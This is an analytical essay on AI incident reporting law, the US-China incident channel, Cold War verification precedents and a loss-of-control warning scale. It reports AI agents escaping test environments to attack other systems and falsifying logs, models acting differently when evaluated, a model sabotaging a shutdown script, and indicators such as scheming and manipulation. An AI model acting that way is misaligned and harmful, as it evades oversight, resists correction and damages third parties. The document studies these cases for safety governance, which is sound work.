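# Early warning and prevention of AI incidents, and what arms-control verification can teach

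## Incidents, warnings and verification

Early warning and prevention of AI incidents is the part of AI governance that deals with danger before an AI system has done harm. Most of the law on AI incidents applies later. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require AI developers to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong, usually within days of finding out. Researchers and officials have proposed acting sooner, through channels for governments to talk to each other, systems that collect signs of danger and pass on alerts, limits agreed in advance, and outside checks on developers. Supporters of outside checks often look to arms control, in which states that deeply distrusted one another learned over decades to count each other's missiles and inspect each other's sites. Sceptics reply that missiles are large enough for satellites to photograph,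 whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

### Incidents, near misses and precursors

The work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, provides a common reference for the basic terms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to include psychological harm and damage to reputation. A company can also cause an incident before anyone uses its model, for instance by infringing copyright while training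 it.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both terms cover the same harms and differ only in whether the harm has happened. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, so Perset and Aranda classify it as a hazard.

A precursor is an observable event or behaviour that tends to come before a serious incident. Calling something a precursor requires reason to think that serious incidents usually follow it, whereas one can identify a near miss by looking at the event alone.

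Events in 2026 illustrate these terms. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. An escaped agent on the open internet is a hazard. If staff had stopped it before it attacked anything, the episode would have been a near miss. It became an incident once an attack damaged someone else's systems. If agents usually probed the edges of their test environment before escaping, that probing would be a precursor that developers could watch for.

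### From precursor to recovery

Chinese emergency law offers a convenient timeline, dividing an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Harm occurs between the second and third phases. China has used this scheme for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply it to generative AI.

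Limits come first in this sequence. Before any particular danger has appeared, a government or developer decides what nobody may do, or what must happen once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue for such limits. They want developers to announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, which results will trigger a response, and which safeguards will follow. They compare this to fire safety, where they are more interested in building codes than in fire escapes. Verification begins alongside the limits, because a checker needs a commitment to check against, and it continues for as long as the commitment lasts.

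Early warning starts with the first precursor that somebody notices. The time between the warning and the harm is the lead time, and a warning's usefulness depends on what people can do in that time. If a safety team needs two days to shut down a compromised system, an alert one hour before the harm comes too late to prevent it but may still help the team reduce it.

Under most current law, notification comes after the harm and begins the response phase. It gives the authorities the facts they need to contain the damage and investigate the cause. Recovery follows, with repairs, compensation and changes to the rules. Governments can communicate with each other before or after the harm. For example, the United States and China could use a channel to ask about a suspicious event or to give an assurance that a damaging one was an accident.

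Going "beyond notification" therefore means shifting effort to the period before harm occurs. Incident reports can still help with this, since one company's incident can warn another. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice, which opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73, the EU's reporting rule, lists early detection of risks among the rule's aims. That aim makes sense for small failures that recur, because a good account of the first case can prevent later ones, but it makes much less sense for an event so large that the first case is a catastrophe.

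### What the notification rules require

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which has four branches: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of Union law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Each describes something that has already happened, though infringement of rights is a partial exception because a company can break such a law before anyone can point to an injury.

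The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and infrastructure failures. The national authority then has seven days to take measures. In an ordinary case, the rules therefore allow up to 22 days between discovery and the first official step.

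The starting date for the Article 73 duty is less clear than the deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026, but the amending law set out in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Article 73 covers only those systems, so the duty may have little practical effect until the postponed obligations begin.

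The most advanced general-purpose models, the kind behind well-known chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act and a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues point out that companies can use it to show they are meeting binding duties, and that those that do not sign must show this another way. Its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would cover only about five to 15 providers. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines that run from when a company learns that its model was involved. It allows two days for the gravest disruption of infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

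The five-day duty expressly covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out. Theft of weights usually comes before any harm, because a thief has to use the model before anyone suffers. As the measure is worded, the company must therefore report the theft even if nobody has been hurt yet. However, the code adopts the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harmful result, so a company could argue that a theft with no visible damage is not yet a serious incident. That is the weaker reading, because the measure specifically mentions stolen weights, but the text does not rule it out.

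The code defines near misses but asks for data on them only as part of a pattern that may be connected to a serious incident, and companies can leave that item out of the initial report. These provisions do not require companies to report a near miss with no connection to an incident. One of the code's recitals calls for keeping records in advance, because relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. Signatories also assess risks before release and estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk. But a company can carry out these duties to assess and document risk without ever telling the regulator about a particular alarming event.

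California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), names four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
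- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the only incident-reporting trigger in SB 53 that requires no confirmed harm (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the EU code would call for a report within five days, while SB 53 would not require an incident report.

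California's 24-hour rule is narrower than an early-warning duty because it applies only when an event has already met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Another provision covers an earlier stage by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Both the summaries and the incident reports are confidential, and the office's first public digest of incidents is not due until January 2027.

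| What has to be reported | Deadline | Does the duty wait for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | No, on the wording of the measure |
| AI Act and EU code: a death | 10 days | Yes |
| AI Act and EU code: serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |
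| AI Act and EU code: infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The infringement is enough |
| SB 53: injury or death from tampered or stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53: a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days | No |
| SB 53: a critical safety incident with an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | The event must already qualify as an incident |
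| SB 53: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Every 3 months by default | No |

Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting. A shorter deadline makes companies report sooner, but it does not by itself make them report before harm occurs. Extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which California is considering, might do so. Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make this change in September 2026, after the agents' escapes, and the state published its recommendations for new legislation in November.

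Lawmakers had reasons to tie these duties to harm. A death or a power cut is a definite event that a company knows it has to report. "Something that could have gone wrong" is much vaguer, and a large developer might see such things every day. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes both sides of the argument in the United States. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a national incident database, with compulsory reporting for the gravest events and voluntary reporting for near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could yield little useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His objection is stronger against a duty to report every oddity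 than against a short list of grave events, such as the theft of model weights, that a company can recognise whether or not anyone has been hurt.

### Monitoring and verification

All the duties above depend on a company telling the truth about itself. Arms control developed around the same problem, and its practitioners distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information about an activity. Verification is using that information, along with other evidence, to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement.

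Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 500 long-range missiles each. One declares that it has 480, including 30 at a particular base. The other photographs the base from space every week. This is monitoring, and states often do it without a treaty. One week the photographs show 40 missiles. They might all be real and the declaration false, or ten might be dummies, or the treaty might allow missiles to pass through the base on their way to repair. Verification is deciding which explanation fits, perhaps after asking questions or sending inspectors. Even a perfect count at that base would not show whether the state had more missiles at undeclared sites.

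The distinction matters for AI because current rules produce many declarations and few checks on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it forbids materially false statements about whether they follow it. It does not require them to let an independent party check their compliance. Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on this, including outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their frameworks. Verification is even more limited between rival states, because neither can send its own regulator into the other's laboratories.

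People who want to act before harm occurs disagree about where to begin, and much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether serious AI incidents have precursors that someone could recognise in time, without so many false alarms that people start ignoring the warnings. The second is whether inspectors can check conduct when the evidence they need may include the secrets a company or state most wants to protect. The third is whether anyone will act, because a government that receives a clear warning, or proof of a broken promise, may still decide that acting is not worth it.

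## The case for starting with communication between governments

Some argue that rival governments should start by making sure they can reach each other and getting used to doing so, because this step asks the least of them. Limits agreed in advance require both sides to share a view of what is dangerous, and verification requires each to let the other look at things it would prefer to hide, but governments can exchange messages without doing either. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking" before a crisis comes. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, count a voluntary channel among the least burdensome tools the two governments have for managing the risks of AI.

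Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and starts copying files from a Chinese hospital network. The hospital's staff can see that the intrusion comes from American servers, but not whether anyone ordered it. Chinese officials may have only hours to decide how to treat it. If the American government already knows about the escape, it can tell them what happened, which addresses the agent is using and how to block it.

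A third country, Australia, has already reported a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. VOA also cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if the health portal had been Chinese, it is unclear how Washington would have assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche calling a hotline a step in the right direction.

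A reassuring message proves little by itself, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Technical details that help the victim shut the agent out are better evidence, because an attacker would usually lose something by sharing them.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the arrangements between the United States and China are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The planned talks and incident channel could make each side more transparent to the other, and so reduce the chance that an accident or a misreading leads to a conflict neither wanted. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

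On this view, the channel is worth considering even though it does nothing to slow the AI race. Lonergan thinks both governments have reasons to want it. Both are pursuing the military advantages of AI but worry about what happens when AI enters the decisions of two nuclear-armed powers. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

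Governments can agree to such measures fairly easily because neither side gives anything up by joining, but for the same reason, neither loses much by ignoring them later. Supporters mostly accept this weakness because they see few alternatives. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

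### What the Cold War agreements required

Lonergan looks to the Cold War for precedents. Five agreements from that period are useful here, and they differ considerably in what they required governments to do.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It carried typed text, which gave each side a written record and time to translate. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not require them to report anything in particular or to reply. During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area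 were going to investigate.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents specified what to report. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also had to give notice if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, where this could create such a risk. Each side had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its territory towards the other country. Several of these duties applied before any harm occurred, unlike those in most AI reporting law. The closest AI equivalent would be a duty to tell the other side about an escaped agent before it had damaged anything.

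The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 addressed harassment between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had sometimes led to collisions. It went further than notification by regulating conduct. Commanders were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and ships watching a formation had to keep a safe distance. The two navies also had to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

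The 1986 convention on early notification followed the Chernobyl disaster, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. It requires states to notify any country that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for safety. They must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what they know about its cause and the spread of the material. States don't have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they may.

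In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres at first exchanged launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required, and later handled data under arms-reduction treaties. Their staff dealt with routine, standardised messages, while the hotline remained available to the leaders. Elmgren and Koh note that a State Department official runs the American centre with a senior military officer as deputy, and they suggest similarly pairing a diplomat with a technical expert for AI.

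All of these agreements except the hotline depended on events that both sides could describe in advance, such as a missile launch or a near-collision between ships. The United States and China have no shared description of an AI incident.

### The US-China channel

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that affirmation took a year of hard diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

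Accounts of what went wrong differ. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both sides for relying on generalist diplomats and security officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts more of the blame on Beijing, saying the Americans sent leading technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. Both accounts suggest that a new dialogue needs technically competent people on the Chinese side, and the Asia Society's implies that the American side needs them too.

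After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a new government dialogue on AI, but Washington issued no matching statement at first. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust around the idea, including accusations of AI theft.

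Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold another round of the wider dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the phrase does not limit the talks to machines that outperform people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account used "AI".

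The announcement left most practical questions open. In early October, a week after the summit, an Axios headline still described the system as something the United States was going to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Less than a week later, VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational. Until then, the two governments had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

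Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent presented an agreement on military AI as a major achievement. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both sides hold to it, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

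But the evidence for that commitment is thin. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as "major" and how much human involvement is enough.

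China's account of the meeting also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The day after the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Reports of the meeting don't mention an opening date for the incident channel or an agreed definition of an incident.

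The latest news, from early December, covers military contacts more broadly. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval and other officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress amid disagreements within the American administration. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

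### Unanswered calls

One objection is that China and the United States already have hotlines, and these have failed when they were most needed. Elmgren and Koh, who support a new channel, report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. They add that a separate telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that China left it unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

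In all four cases Beijing had a grievance, and silence was one way to express it. Elmgren and Koh try to design a channel that avoids this problem. They would put it in civilian agencies, because military links tend to be cut first when relations worsen, and use it regularly between emergencies. It would carry only technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control or theft by criminals. Neither side would have to make concessions to take part, so in theory neither could gain much by threatening to leave. Elmgren and Koh accept that political shocks could still disrupt any channel between the two countries.

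This answers part of the objection. If criminals steal a powerful model and use it against both countries, Beijing has little reason to ignore an American warning. But if an American AI agent has just disabled a Chinese hospital, the situation looks much more like 1999 or 2001. Elmgren and Koh would also handle clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is hostile. The channel would be most useful during that period, before either government had settled on an explanation.

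The Risk Reduction Centers suggest a partial remedy. A voice call fails if nobody picks up, but a staffed desk can receive a written notice even when the leaders refuse to speak. The receiving side's engineers could then block a dangerous agent without anyone in Beijing agreeing to talk. This would help contain the damage but do less to settle whether the incident was an attack, because the sender would not know whether the other side believed the message.

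### A standing dialogue

An emergency line also needs people who know each other and agree on what the messages mean. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body to provide this, with four functions:

- **Shared definitions.** The two sides would agree on what counts as an AI risk or incident and sort them into types. The investor Stephen Wu, in written comments to the news agency AFP, named this as one of the real questions about a hotline: does "incident" include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash?
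- **Routine information sharing.** Officials would exchange information about risks, incidents and their own domestic rules. This is where early warning could come in, since one side could describe a worrying pattern before it caused harm in the other country.
- **Notification procedures.** These would settle who contacts whom, and when. For their own proposed channel, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side.
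- **Consultation and review after an incident.** The two sides would go over what happened and how the notification worked, so that the next one might go better.

Work on definitions can draw on existing talks between American and Chinese experts at universities and think tanks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these meetings, known as "Track Two" talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that they have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, along with terminology and confidence-building. The participants cannot commit their governments, but officials could borrow their vocabulary.

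Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in it. Their proposed dialogue would have a coordinating group and several subgroups, with members including technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases.

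The maritime talks cover routine business. In Shanghai in November 2026, the two sides reviewed a year of encounters under their agreed rules of behaviour, discussed how to make such encounters safer and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Although the talks are the model for a crisis-proof dialogue, Beijing suspended them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, as UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes. They returned after 20 months with their rules and routines intact, which is probably the best argument for building something similar for AI.

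The comparison is also weaker because the officers at the maritime talks command the ships and aircraft they discuss and can review an encounter against agreed rules. Most advanced AI belongs to private companies, so the officials in an AI dialogue would be discussing systems that other people run.

### Military incidents

Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes two kinds of measures for military AI that a communication channel might support. In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, she uses "governance regimes" for measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely, which range from joint statements to binding agreements, and "preparedness regimes" for measures meant to limit the harm if a crisis happens anyway. Her main concern is protecting civilians, and she thinks the two leading AI powers have a special responsibility to do so.

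Sisson also told VOA that officials should distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The first call mainly for an explanation and help with containment, while the second call for deterrence and diplomacy. If either affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she said, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

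Deciding which crises to work on first is harder. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a reply to Sisson from Tsinghua University, Xiao notes Sisson's admission that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is. Xiao thinks Sisson's suggestions for ranking crises offer some hints, but sees a deeper obstacle in the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other. If a government proposes restricting one military use of AI first, its rival may suspect that it chose that use because the rival is ahead in it. This is a reason to give preparedness some priority, because a working line of communication is useful whichever crisis comes, and the two governments can build one without agreeing on how likely each crisis is.

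### Whether governments have the facts

The other main objection is that officials may have no information to send. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a translated essay from October 2026, that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information a channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. State laws exist, but they do not by themselves get the information to the federal officials who would speak to Beijing. A new federal task force is developing ways to report AI incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them.

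The government also has limited means of finding out for itself. Lee and Hedlin note that the Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

China has the opposite difficulty. Its government has broad power over technology companies and has recently required safety testing and protections against loss of control. But responsibility is spread across several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the top experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. The Asia Society briefing finds the same gap between expertise and authority in both countries, and warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless capable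 agencies support it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh agree that poor information at home could cause confusion abroad. But they expect a channel to take time to negotiate, and they think AI risks are advancing too quickly for governments to finish their domestic systems before starting on it.

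Their position is the more persuasive one for large, visible incidents. A government can learn of these from victims, journalists or the company itself, and an imperfect message is better than none. The argument is weaker for warnings. The early signs of trouble are often visible only inside the company, so governments could open a channel and still have nothing to share until after the harm.

Lee and Hedlin therefore propose domestic remedies. They want the US government to require testing of advanced models and set rules for outside auditors. An industry body or a public agency would choose and pay the auditors, so that they did not depend on the companies they audit. In China, they want the internet regulator to set reporting requirements, and technical bodies to develop and validate the tests and have enough computing power to run them.

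## The case for early-warning systems

A channel between governments can carry a warning only after somebody has noticed a danger and decided that it matters. Supporters of early-warning systems want an organised way to do this. They think signs of serious trouble usually exist before the harm, but are scattered among people who each see a small part. A permanent system could collect the signs, assess them together and alert those who can act.

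In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, argues from past disasters that followed warnings. An FBI memo flagged suspicious students at Arizona flight schools before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers warned that cold weather could weaken the Challenger space shuttle's seals before it exploded in 1986. Several analyses predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima plant's defences before its meltdown in 2011.

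Easterly chose these cases because disasters followed, so we can't use them to estimate how often similar signs were not followed by disaster. She accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action. But she argues that if people can prevent the worst outcomes at all, they will have to act before the evidence is complete.

### The four parts of a warning system

Disaster agencies usually divide a warning system into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring, passing on the alert, and readiness to respond. In a town on a river, for example, engineers map which streets would flood at each water level. Gauges upstream measure the river, and forecasters work out when the peak will arrive. Someone then has to get a message to the people in those streets, in words they understand, and those people need somewhere to go and enough time to get there. If any part fails, the others are much less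 useful.

For AI, knowledge of the risk means knowing how a model could lead to serious harm and who would suffer. Flood engineers have decades of measurements, and analysts of AI-enabled cyberattacks have a comparable record because people attacked computer networks long before AI could help them. Nobody has a record of catastrophic losses of control over AI, so analysts have to reason from experiments, small incidents and an understanding of how the systems work.

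Monitoring draws on developers' tests of their models, logs of what AI agents do on a network, reports from users and outside researchers, and intelligence about models in other countries. Companies hold most of this information.

A safety team might need to alert its own chief executive, then a government, then the hospital whose network an AI agent has entered. Each needs different information. The hospital's technicians need to know which addresses to block, while officials need to know whether other countries are affected. If the danger crosses a border, the proposed incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the alert.

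Readiness means someone has the authority to shut a system down, knows how, and has practised. It also includes measures outside the AI company, such as backups that let a hospital keep working while engineers clean its network.

### Indications and warning

AI models sometimes behave differently when someone is measuring them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research ran in 2025, in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware that someone was evaluating them. This makes AI monitoring look more like the work of Cold War intelligence agencies, which tried to spot preparations for war by an enemy who was hiding them, than like flood forecasting, since a river doesn't change its behavior when someone measures it.

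Those agencies used a method called indications and warning. An analyst starts from the event to be avoided, such as a surprise attack, and asks what the enemy would have to do first. It might cancel soldiers' leave, move fuel forward and deploy missile units. The analyst puts these steps on a list of indicators, the signs the agency watches for, and the agency uses the list to decide where to point its satellites and what to ask its informants. When a photograph shows fuel depots filling up near the border, the agency has an indication, which is documented evidence that an indicator has occurred. Armies also move fuel for exercises, so one indication rarely proves much. Analysts judge the indications together, and a combination of them can trigger a response the government has already prepared.

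Writing the list in advance also guards against wishful thinking. An analyst who decided in January that cancelled leave would be a bad sign will find it harder to explain away in June.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published its adaptation of the method in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote it, drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. They propose seven indicators of a possible loss of control:

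- **Scheming:** a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend while appearing to behave as they want.
- **Manipulation:** a model finds and exploits people who are easy to influence. In one experiment, models learned to target susceptible users even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else.
- **Deception:** a model creates false beliefs, either by misstating facts or by leaving out important ones.
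- **Self-preservation:** a model avoids shutdown, correction or replacement. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials run by Palisade Research.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** a model obtains network access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allow. Operators could detect this from unexpected connections or unusual requests for permission.
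- **Goal misgeneralisation:** a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. One game-playing system learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** a model's safe behaviour gradually erodes as developers update it and people use it.

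Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in use, but their evidence is uneven. They label none of their eleven kinds of case as unauthorised resource acquisition, although the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 have since provided examples. Some of the other labels are very broad. For example, goal misgeneralisation includes AI coding tools producing insecure code, based on researchers finding flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and an indicator that is present every day gives little warning of an incident.

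### Levels from 0 to 5

The seven indicators feed into a scale that officials without technical training can use. The idea comes from scales such as Britain's terrorism threat levels, which security staff use to decide how much protection to put in place.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
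| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different products or uses; two or more indicators in the same system; signs that become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
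| 5, emergency | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

A first sighting of the behaviour in a laboratory raises the assessment from 0 to 1. It reaches 2 when the behaviour appears in ordinary use or when several studies find the same thing, and 3 when separate incidents begin to form a pattern. Ritika Verma, one of the scale's authors, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the move from 3 to 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4 because the system may be hiding what it does or working against its own safeguards.

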